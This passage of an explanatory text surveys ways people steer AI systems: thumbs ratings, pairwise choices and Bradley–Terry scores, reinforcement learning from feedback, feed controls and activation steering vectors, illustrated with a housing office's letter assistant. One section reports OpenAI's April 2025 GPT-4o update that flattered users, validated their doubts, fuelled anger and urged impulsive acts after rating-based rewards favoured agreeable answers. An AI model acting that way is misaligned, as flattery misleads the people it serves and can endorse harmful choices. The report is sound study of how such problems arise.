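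A score of 100% on 120 letters does not show that the assistant never drops a detail. If it dropped one in 2.5% of letters, 120 independent letters would still all be complete about 5% of the time, because 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Repeated runs of the same request are not fully independent, so the true rate could be higher than 2.5%. Even at 2.5%, an office that sends 200 letters a week would send five incomplete ones on average, so the code that checks for the appeal deadline should stay in place.

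The operator can next remove one sentence of the instruction at a time and run the requests again. If removing "Leave out small talk" changes nothing, the operator can delete it permanently, which leaves less text to conflict with later additions. The operator should also test the instruction in combination with others that will occur in practice, such as a clerk's request for two pages or "use plain words" in her saved preferences.

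The operator should wait until then to use the 40 requests it kept aside. Staff from each team compare the old and new letters without knowing which is which. The operator reports each team's choices separately, because a good average could hide worse letters to elderly tenants. It saves the instruction with the date and the model's version, and runs the same requests again whenever the model changes.

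## Steering by rating outputs and choosing between them

Software can also learn from the judgements staff make when they compare two letters without knowing which instruction produced each. Rating a letter or choosing between two is easier for a clerk than writing an instruction, because she only has to recognise a good letter. But each rating or choice gives the system very little information about what she wants, and it has to infer the rest.

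### What a click leaves out

If the operator puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each draft, a clerk might press thumbs-down on a letter that is accurate, chatty and a page and a half long. The rating shows that she disliked the letter, but not whether she objected to its length, tone or advice. A thumbs-up is no clearer, because it applies to the whole letter, even if she didn't notice that a phone number was missing. A missing rating is ambiguous too, because a satisfied clerk may send the letter without rating it.

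A user's choice between two drafts shows which one she prefers for that request, but not why, or whether she would be willing to send either. The operator can learn more from each choice by offering drafts that differ in only one respect, such as length.

Pressing "not interested" on a post or video in a feed doesn't show how much the person wants to block or for how long. Someone who dismisses a video about knee surgery may dislike the channel, be squeamish about operations, or have seen the video already. According to Meta's *User Control*, hiding a post on Facebook trains the company's systems to deliver fewer posts like it, but posts can be alike in subject, author or style.

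### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to learn from choices is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score $s$ and links scores to choices by the formula that Fradkin and colleagues used to predict votes from values. Here the operator has the votes and wants the scores, so it needs the formula in reverse:

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)}{\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)}.$$

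Suppose clerks compare a short letter, A, with a medium one, B, and choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons. A's score is then ln(75/25) = 1.10 higher than B's. They choose B over a long letter, C, in 60 of 100 comparisons, so B's score is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than C's. A therefore leads C by about 1.5, and the formula predicts that clerks would choose A over C 82% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. If they chose A only half the time, a single score per letter would be too simple to describe their preferences.

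In post-training, developers extend this idea with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a second network to predict the scores of texts that nobody has compared, then adjust the language model to write texts that score highly.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three would change nothing, so the letter with the top score may still be a bad one. The scores also don't show whether the clerks agree. A difference of 1.10 could mean that every clerk picks A over B three times out of four, or that three-quarters of the clerks always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the second case, a quarter of the staff need a different letter.

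### Ratings depend on what came before

A system that treats ratings as a fixed reward assumes that the same letter will always earn the same rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people don't rate this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and the researchers converted its position to a number between −50 and 50.

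The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. On its first two walks, some workers saw a "bad" dog that cut across the green squares, others an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and others a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. Workers who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that walk an average of +9.8, while those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

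MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such ratings resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current behaviour. $V^\pi(s)$ is the value it can expect from situation $s$ if it acts as usual, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as usual. For a single letter, the advantage is its value minus the average value of the letters the assistant currently writes. A letter worth 6 has an advantage of +2 when the average is 4, and −2 when the average is 8. Once the average reaches 6, the same letter has an advantage of zero, which would explain why trainers give less praise as a learner improves. Fatigue could also explain the drop in praise, but not why workers punished a step after one dog and praised the same step after another.

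People may also use ratings as encouragement. A worker who praised the formerly bad dog for its detour may have thought the step good by comparison, or may have known it was second-best and wanted to reward progress. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a system that treats the praise as an absolute rating will learn that the detour is the goal. A clerk creates the same problem if she gives a letter a thumbs-up for being shorter than yesterday's when it is still too long.

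MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that could unlearn a behaviour when its trainer praised it less over time, because its learning method did not allow for this. Their method, COACH, treats each rating as an estimate of the action's advantage and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. If the trainer gives no feedback, the action's likelihood stays the same. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later applied the approach to deep neural networks.

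The effect may have been stronger because the workers knew they were training a dog and had been told beforehand how good it was. It may be weaker for a clerk who rates drafts between phone calls and may not think of herself as a teacher. Still, the operator should store the model version with every rating, because a letter that gets a thumbs-down in June may be better than one that got a thumbs-up in January. Asking clerks to choose between two drafts avoids much of the problem, because they judge the drafts against each other.

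### Steering a picture by choosing variations

In the methods so far, people's judgements train the model. Vafa and colleagues let a single person use choices to get closer to the picture she wanted, without changing the model. Participants in their trial tried to recreate a target picture that the same image generator had made. They typed a prompt to get a first picture. The software then showed two variations of it, and they could choose either one or keep the current picture. This happened four times, with each new pair based on the picture they had selected. They could not edit the prompt.

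To make a variation, the software changes the random noise from which the generator builds a picture. If $z$ is the noise behind the current picture and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise, the new starting point is

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}}.$$

The number $s$ sets how much the noise changes. When $s$ is 0.1, nearly all of the old noise remains. When it is 1, the noise is entirely new, so the variation shares only the prompt with the current picture. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant.

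Small changes waste rounds when the picture is far from the target, while large ones undo progress. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good size of change for each round. Practising on real people would have been expensive, so they wrote a simulated user that had access to the target and always chose the picture most similar to it. They measured similarity with DreamSim, an automatic score designed to match human judgement. In each of 60,000 practice runs, the program picked one of ten sizes for every round, and its reward was how much more similar the last picture was to the target than the first. Over time it picked sizes that had worked well more often, but it still tried ones it had seldom used. The program was never given the target itself, so it could work for real users, whose targets are in their heads.

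The researchers recruited 500 people to compare this method with rewriting the prompt, allowing five pictures in each case. Some tried to match ordinary images, and others abstract tile patterns that are hard to describe. These are the shares of cases in which the last picture was closer to the target than the first:

| Means of steering | Ordinary images | Abstract tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
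| Choosing variations, without reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing variations, with reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The average gain in similarity was more than twice as large with reinforcement learning as with prompts, at 0.053 compared with 0.025 for ordinary images and 0.072 compared with 0.029 for tiles. The full method's advantage over prompts is well outside the margin of error, but reinforcement learning's contribution is less certain, especially for tiles, where it raised the success rate by only four percentage points.

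The trial may have favoured choosing in two ways. People who chose variations could keep a picture they liked, while those who rewrote a prompt got a new picture each time and could end on a worse one. A "go back" button might have helped the people rewriting prompts nearly as much as the variations did. DreamSim also provided both the training reward and the final score, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning could be specific to that measure.

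The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model with 860 million parameters, because they needed to alter the generator's noise and serve hundreds of people on a university budget. A newer generator that follows prompts more closely might narrow the gap.

Bentley (2025) calls the approach "Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering" in *The Steerability of Generative Models*. It would be harder to use for letters than for pictures, which a person can compare at a glance. A clerk would have to read two new letters in every round and might choose the better-sounding one without noticing that it no longer included the appeal deadline. The housing assistant could more sensibly offer two versions of just the opening paragraph.

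### Buttons and typed requests on feeds

Recommendation feeds have collected ratings from the public for much longer than chatbots have. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons worked. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser tool. In a randomised experiment, participants rejected videos, and the researchers checked whether YouTube later recommended similar ones. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the similarity.

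The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. A participant told Mozilla that the algorithm seemed "incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". One user removed a video about how eating cookie dough for lunch affected a grandmother's bones. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens more videos about people who had swallowed lava lamps, glow sticks or silica gel.

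According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which apply to a particular video or channel and not to a whole topic. That is a fair point about the figures, since a button can work as its designers intended and still score badly on Mozilla's test. But the person who wanted to stop seeing medical horror stories still had no button for rejecting the topic, and YouTube didn't show her how it had interpreted her click.

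Several companies now let people type such requests. On 22 October 2026, YouTube began letting viewers describe what they want to see, for example "guided meditations under 10 minutes", and save the result as a separate feed. The feature is open to signed-in users in the United States who are at least 13, use YouTube in English and keep their watch history on (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). A feed expires after 30 days without use. The ordinary Home feed remains alongside the custom ones (The News International, 2026, *YouTube custom feeds could finally fix your homepage*), so a badly worded request does limited damage.

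On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can ask for more or less of a topic by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request changes their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests.

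Typed requests can express distinctions that a button cannot. For example, "No more videos about people poisoning themselves, but keep the cookery" names a topic and an exception. The user still has to know what to ask for, which is difficult if she doesn't know why the feed shows her these videos. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" makes this easier by listing the topics the system has inferred she likes, so she can remove the wrong ones. Instagram says, in a statement reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, that language models made this possible because they can describe clusters of posts in ordinary words. The controls reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that they don't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

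A feed may not follow a typed request. Meta's announcement of Dear Algo includes no measurements. Researchers could repeat Mozilla's experiment with typed requests, counting how many unwanted posts each request prevents and how many welcome ones it removes.

### When everyone's ratings change one model

ChatGPT users who rated answers in early 2025 helped to change the model for everyone, whereas a viewer who dislikes a video mainly affects her own feed. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

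The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

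The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a small preference for agreeable answers can grow in training. If users choose an agreeable answer over a candid one 55% of the time, the agreeable answer's score is higher by only ln(55/45) = 0.20. But a model that learns solely to maximise the score will give the agreeable answer every time, including to users who chose the candid one. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for her holiday plans also contributes to the model praising another user's plan to stop taking medication, which she has not endorsed.

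OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model, but a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users tend to give sycophantic answers a thumbs-up. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

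On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and the next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to block a release over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, even when user trials look good. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but some may stay satisfied for years with a model that always agrees with them.

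### Deciding what a rating changes

If the housing assistant has a thumbs-down button, the operator must decide whose letters each rating affects. A model trained on everyone's ratings will suit the largest team, at the expense of the few clerks who write to elderly tenants. Training on each clerk's ratings separately would protect them, but one person may take months to supply enough ratings. Training by team is a reasonable compromise. Tenants don't rate the letters, so staff ratings should never be able to remove the appeal deadline.

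How quickly a change should take effect depends on how many people it reaches. The assistant can adjust one clerk's drafts at once if she can see the change and reverse it. A change to a whole team's letters should wait until the operator has run the new version on saved requests and checked the results by some means other than ratings. Temporary changes can also expire, as requests on Threads do after three days, but expiry suits lasting preferences poorly because the clerk would have to keep repeating them.

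A temporary request for posts on Threads can still affect a user's feed after it expires. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explained that if people engage with a lot of the posts they requested, this should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. A user who asks for three days of basketball may therefore get it for much longer. Threads labels the requested posts, so she can tell why they appeared.

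The clerk can't learn any of this from a thumbs-down button alone. The operator could replace it with two buttons, "Change this letter" and "Change my future letters", and add a separate form for suggesting changes to the whole team's letters. When the assistant acts on past ratings, it could put a note above the draft, such as "Shorter because you rejected three long letters", with a link to undo the change. The clerk could then correct the mistake if she had rejected those letters for their tone.

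## Steering with sliders that act on the model's activations

With a slider, the clerk can set how much shorter she wants a long letter to be, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. The slider's effect depends on the software behind it. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust eight dimensions of a chatbot's personality, and the software wrote their settings into the prompt with each message. The sliders in Malleable Prompting changed the probability of each next word. Other sliders act earlier, by adding a steering vector to the activations from which the model calculates those probabilities.

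### Making and applying a steering vector

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. The open model Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 activations per token. Many traits of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so moving the activations in that direction strengthens the trait.

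To find the direction, researchers run the model on examples that have the trait and examples that lack it. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

$$v = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}.$$

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 250 pairs of examples for each trait. One pair offered the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the text ended with the choice of 10 dollars and the other with the choice of 100, so the difference between them captures something like impatience. When the model later writes an answer, the software adds the vector at one layer for every new token:

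$$a' = a + \lambda v.$$

The strength $\lambda$ is what a slider can control. A negative strength pushes the text away from the trait.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, one that rises with formality and one that rises with length. Two formal letters have activations (7, 5) and (9, 7), which average (8, 6). Two chatty letters have (3, 3) and (5, 5), which average (4, 4). The steering vector is (8, 6) − (4, 4) = (4, 2). If a new draft has activations (4, 3), adding the vector gives (6, 4) at a strength of 0.5, (8, 5) at a strength of 1, and (2, 2) at a strength of −0.5.

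The slider made the draft longer as well as more formal because the formal examples happened to be longer. A clerk who types "more formal" may get the same side effect, but with the slider, the operator can find the cause. If the operator chooses formal and chatty letters of equal length, the second number in the vector becomes zero. But a real model has thousands of activations, and the operator can match examples only on traits it has thought of.

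### Letting the model's own drafts suggest the sliders

Someone normally has to name a trait before anyone can make a vector for it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) is a writing tool that proposes the traits itself. When a user enters a prompt, the model writes 30 drafts. The software averages each draft's layer 21 activations over all its tokens, which gives one point per draft. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the 30 points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. DimSteer keeps the top three directions.

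These directions have no names, and the mathematics doesn't determine which end is "more". A separate model, Llama 3 8B, therefore compares drafts from the two ends, gives the direction a short label such as "Urgency", and decides which end has more of it. After removing near-duplicates, the software shows the user between one and three sliders, with sample text for each end. The sliders change the activations $h$ for each token as follows:

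$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \sum_k \alpha_k \hat v_k.$$

Here $\hat v_k$ is the direction for slider $k$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_k$ is the slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$, the length of the activation vector $h$, makes the change proportional to that length. If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a slider at 0.5 with direction (1, 0) moves it to (5.5, 4).

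The software can find a slider for a trait only if the trait varies among the drafts. If all 30 letters are equally chatty, the clerk will see no slider for formality, but she can type "formality" and the software will make a vector from contrasting examples. In an earlier test, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people what sliders they would like for 20 prompts and got 245 requests. About 73% of the discovered directions matched a request, but they covered only 44% of what people asked for. With two directions per prompt, they could have covered at most about 52%.

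Sixteen people experienced at prompting then tried the tool. Each revised five short texts twice with the same model, once by typing instructions and once with sliders. Four of the texts were descriptions or workplace messages that everyone revised, and each participant chose the fifth.

| Measure | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
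| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Time per task (mean) | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Changes per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |

With sliders, people made more changes in less time and felt equally successful. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have come up with these changes when writing a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't "think of how to describe it", and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance". Recognising a useful change is easier than naming one, so sliders like these could narrow the gulf of envisioning.

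However, people gave that answer after seeing the sliders, in a single rating that covered all their tasks. Mallavarapu and Gu also asked eight other people to judge the labels for the four shared texts one at a time. These people said they would have thought of 52% of the labels unaided, and they found 81% useful. For labels that the chat model GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested after reading only the prompt, the figures were 68% and 84%. Searching the activations may therefore turn up less obvious ideas, but an operator could get useful sliders by asking a chat model for a list of traits. The main experiment can't separate the benefit of the discovered traits from the benefit of having sliders at all.

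Nine participants felt more in control with sliders and seven with typing, and they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider half of the experiment. Several participants asked for both. The experiment therefore tested sliders as a replacement for typing, though a real product would probably combine them.

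The time saved may also depend on the model, Qwen3.5-4B, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might need fewer typed corrections. Only the participants judged the finished texts, so equal perceived success doesn't establish equal quality. They were also unsure whether the sliders changed only what their labels described (median rating 4.5 out of 7), and 13 of the 16 opened a view that marked the changes.

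### Who sets the strength

A slider lets the user set the steering strength, but software can also infer it from her choices or messages. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 14 people who asked for gift ideas, holiday plans, restaurants and recipes. Each task had its own vector, such as one running from budget to luxury for gifts.

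In the SELECT design, the user moves a slider between −100 and 100 during the conversation. In CALIBRATE, she compares two answers with different strengths before the conversation starts. Suppose answer A has a strength of −60 and answer B has a strength of 40. If she slightly prefers B, the software moves A halfway towards B, to −10, and asks again. After two or three rounds, it sets the strength to the average of the two. In LEARN, the user doesn't operate a control. If she complains that a gift is too expensive, the software moves the strength towards budget and displays the new value.

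Participants rated their own preferences beforehand. To measure the preference expressed in an answer, Bo and colleagues compared its text with Yelp reviews, for example of cheap and expensive businesses. They then calculated correlations, for which 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Design | User's preference and answers | Strength and answers | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
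| SELECT | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 people |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 people |
| LEARN | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 people |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.11 | n/a | Nobody |

CALIBRATE's answers fitted people's preferences best, but the steering strengths it set were almost unrelated to what the answers expressed, so the vector probably doesn't explain the good fit. Typed corrections may have produced much of it. For example, one participant's calibration ended at −75, strongly towards budget, and the participant then repeatedly typed requests for "reputable or designer options". The evidence for SELECT is stronger, because its answers followed both the slider and the user's preference.

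Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary chatbot was a weak baseline, since it had no saved preferences and gave people no help with writing a prompt. Even so, none of the three steering designs scored significantly higher than it for satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of future use. People did expect all three designs to remember their preferences better than the chatbot would.

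In interviews, participants who liked SELECT valued being in charge, while one who liked LEARN wanted to "just dump my thoughts" and let the model handle them. Another found LEARN's display of what it had inferred "judgy". One participant pointed out that a user and a chatbot may understand the word on a slider differently, and preferred CALIBRATE because its questions are about actual answers. The housing office could get some of that benefit by showing a sample opening sentence at each end of the formality slider.

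### Reading the activations as well as changing them

Some participants in that study wanted to edit what LEARN had inferred about them. TalkTuner, a research dashboard from 2024, lets users see and change what a chatbot assumes about them. A clerk with a similar dashboard could see that the housing assistant was treating her as a beginner and correct that assumption, without guessing why its explanations were so long.

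A display can also track the model's own behaviour. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a display that scores a chatbot's traits from its activations during a conversation. Every participant first talked to the chatbot without the display, and some then used it in another conversation. The display made people better at judging how the chatbot's behaviour drifted. Wrong scores can mislead users, so the researchers first checked the scores in simulated conversations, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote messages designed to bring out each of 12 extremes of behaviour.

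In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for reading and changing the activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. Their task was to correct the model. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had split CLIP's activations into components that people can often name, such as "woman". The tool ranked these components by how much they contributed to a wrong answer. A slider $m$ between −1 and 1 then changed a component's activation from $a$ to $a(1+m)$, so −1 removed it and 1 doubled it.

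In one task, words written on a picture misled the model about what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job. All eight experts corrected both faults, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the written words and 1.5 for the job. Seven did so by suppressing the components they suspected, and only two tried strengthening components that favoured the right answer. Labarta and colleagues think their ranking of the components may have encouraged suppression, since it put the main causes of the wrong answer at the top.

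Six of the experts said they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond to a change. But one corrected the written-words fault by trial and error without recognising what was wrong, and only one understood what the slider did to the activations. Several warned that suppressing a component could affect other answers, or that a correction might work for only one picture. A clerk runs the same risk when she deletes "Friday" from the email sorter because of one email. The faults were also easy to spot in the pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how experts would handle subtler ones.

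### When vectors fail

A slider setting can be too weak for people to notice or so strong that it ruins the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate texts that a model had written using vectors for six emotions, each at eight strengths. According to Labarta and colleagues' summary, strength significantly affected the emotion people perceived for five of the six emotions, but beyond a threshold the text became less and less coherent. The experiment didn't test whether controlling emotion helped anyone complete a task.

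To compare vectors, researchers often use the slope of the model's response. They ask it multiple-choice questions in which one answer, $y^+$, shows the trait and the other, $y^-$, doesn't. For each question they calculate

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. They average $m$ over the questions at several strengths and fit a straight line. If the average is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the slope is 1.5. Many papers call this slope "steerability", though it leaves out the user and her goal.

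A vector can have a positive average slope and still push some inputs the wrong way. Suppose an operator tests a formality vector on ten requests. Seven have a slope of 2 and three have a slope of −1, so the average is 1.1 and the vector appears to work. But for those three requests, moving the slider towards "formal" makes the output less formal. The operator should therefore report the share of inputs with a negative slope alongside the average. As Braun recounts, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. This was partly because models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question.

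Braun tested 36 traits on Llama 2 7B and found that a steering vector worked more reliably when the differences in activations within its pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If the activations in one pair differ by (4, 2) and those in another by (−2, 4), the average is (1, 3), which points 45 degrees away from both, so no single direction represents the trait well. Rewording the examples changed the direction of the vectors but had little effect on how well they worked.

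### Predicting success

An operator would like to know whether a slider will work before building it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that a simple ratio gives a useful indication. It compares the distance between the two groups of examples with the spread inside each group:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

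The top of the fraction is the squared length of the steering vector, and the bottom is the sum of the variances of all the activations in both groups. For the four letters in the earlier example, the squared length is 4² + 2² = 20. Each of the two activations has a variance of 1 in each group, so the ratio is 20/(2 + 2) = 5. If the letters within each group differed more and every variance was 10, the ratio would fall to 0.5.

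Across six models and 38 sets of questions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope. It is easy to calculate because the operator already has the examples. But the questions were all multiple-choice, and a vector that shifts the scores for "A" and "B" might still spoil the writing when the model drafts a letter. Bhattarai and Alhanai also note that they did not show that better separation causes better steering.

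For facts, the choice of layer can determine whether a steering vector has any effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers and counted how often the correct next word already ranked first. Across 24 kinds of question and five models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far a vector could shift the answer. Vectors worked well on questions about continents, which had high scores, but hardly changed the answers to questions about odd and even numbers, which had scores close to zero.

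A low score can mean that the model hasn't represented the fact at that layer, in which case no vector will work. It can also mean that the fact is present in a form that the output step can't read directly. Simple vectors also fail in this case, though Billa suggests that sparse autoencoders might succeed. Researchers often steer at the middle layer, where the test facts in Google's Gemma 2 2B were in this form. A vector could change "London" to "Paris" when added at the layer with the best score, but not at the middle layer. Billa tested questions with one-word answers, so the method doesn't apply directly to the formality of a letter.

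Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They made the steering vectors in two ways and applied them at many strengths, producing 1.4 million complete answers. Another model labelled each answer as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful if it included the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and method.

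Those rates are low partly because they average over every strength, including many that were far too weak or too strong. But the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, and also varied between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength turned unaffected output into nonsense. A formality slider set to 0.6 could therefore work for a repair notice but garble a letter about arrears.

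Formatting and other surface features were harder to steer than more abstract traits. For instance, when Fan and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with the difference between average activations, they succeeded in 12% of outputs for features such as emojis or capital letters, compared with 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. Instructions suit such surface features well, since "use capital letters" is easy to write and check.

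Fan and colleagues also trained a program to predict the outcome from the first few tokens by comparing the activations with and without the vector. Its F1 score was about 0.8 for concepts it had trained on and about 0.7 for new ones. It was best at recognising over-steering, and its most common error was mistaking successes for under-steering. To choose a strength, the software can rank candidate strengths by predicted success, then generate full answers in that order until one works. With up to 20 attempts, this found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every candidate, while generating about 11% as much text. A slider could use such predictions to set its range separately for each letter, although checking the candidates would still take time.

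### Vectors or instructions?

Vectors are in principle more precise than instructions, because an operator can adjust one trait by degrees without rewording anything. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed published results and rated steering vectors as more specific than prompts. They also warned that traits overlap in the activations, so a vector for one can change others. DimSteer's users noticed the same problem.

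Whether a vector or a prompt works better depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, and prompts to Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, vectors scored 51.4 and prompts scored 89.1. Naming a person in a prompt can let the model use what it knows about them, while a vector mostly amplifies a tendency. On this evidence, a vector might make the housing assistant sound calmer, but a prompt would better make it write like an experienced housing lawyer.

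AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests ways of steering models towards specific concepts. According to Ostermann and colleagues, it showed that components from sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simple differences between average activations or vectors trained for the purpose. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering in general often does worse than prompting.

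Their explanation is that an instruction changes the activations strongly for some tokens and hardly at all for others, whereas common steering methods don't follow this pattern. In a letter, the instruction "be formal" matters a lot when the model chooses between "Hi" and "Dear", but should not affect the day of the plumber's visit. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to estimate the right steering strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. This improved on existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, so the gap is not inevitable, though closing it took a more complex method than subtracting two averages.

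Both methods are easy to reverse, since the operator can set the slider to zero or delete the instruction from the prompt. In either case, letters already in the conversation can still influence the next one. A vector has an advantage in long conversations because the software adds it at every token, while an instruction becomes a smaller share of the text. The vector's effect could still differ between the first letter and the twentieth, so the operator would have to test both.

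A constant push on the activations can also weaken the effect of what users type. Bo and colleagues steered five models between budget and luxury while adding requests to the questions. Only Gemma 2 9B changed its answers significantly in response to the requests, so they chose it for their user study. If the housing office used one of the other models, its assistant might no longer adapt when a clerk asked for a different style.

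The biggest obstacle for most operators is that companies selling access to their models don't normally let customers add vectors. The developer can add one for everybody, as Anthropic briefly planned to do in its hidden safeguard for Claude Fable 5. To add its own, an operator would have to run an open model on its own or rented computers. The language models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

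Making a vector takes little work compared with further training. Fan and colleagues used 50 examples with each concept and 50 without, and adding the vector takes little extra computing. Finding a good strength and checking for side effects takes more work. DimSteer also has to generate 30 drafts for every new prompt, and its users waited about 15 seconds each time they moved a slider to a new position. An instruction needs no examples, but the model has to process it again with every request.

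If the housing office already runs an open model, a slider for formality may be worth trying. The operator should leave length, phone numbers and appeal deadlines to written instructions and ordinary code, and limit the slider to settings at which test letters from every team stay accurate and readable. An office that rents a stronger commercial model would have to give it up to get the slider. Before switching, the operator should have staff compare the commercial model's letters, written from a plain instruction, to the open model's letters at the best slider setting.

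## Showing users what a control did and letting them undo it

A clerk who moves the formality slider may feel in control of the letter even if its formality doesn't change. A setting that gives people this feeling without having its stated effect is called a placebo control. An operator that only asks clerks how they like the slider could keep one that does nothing.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

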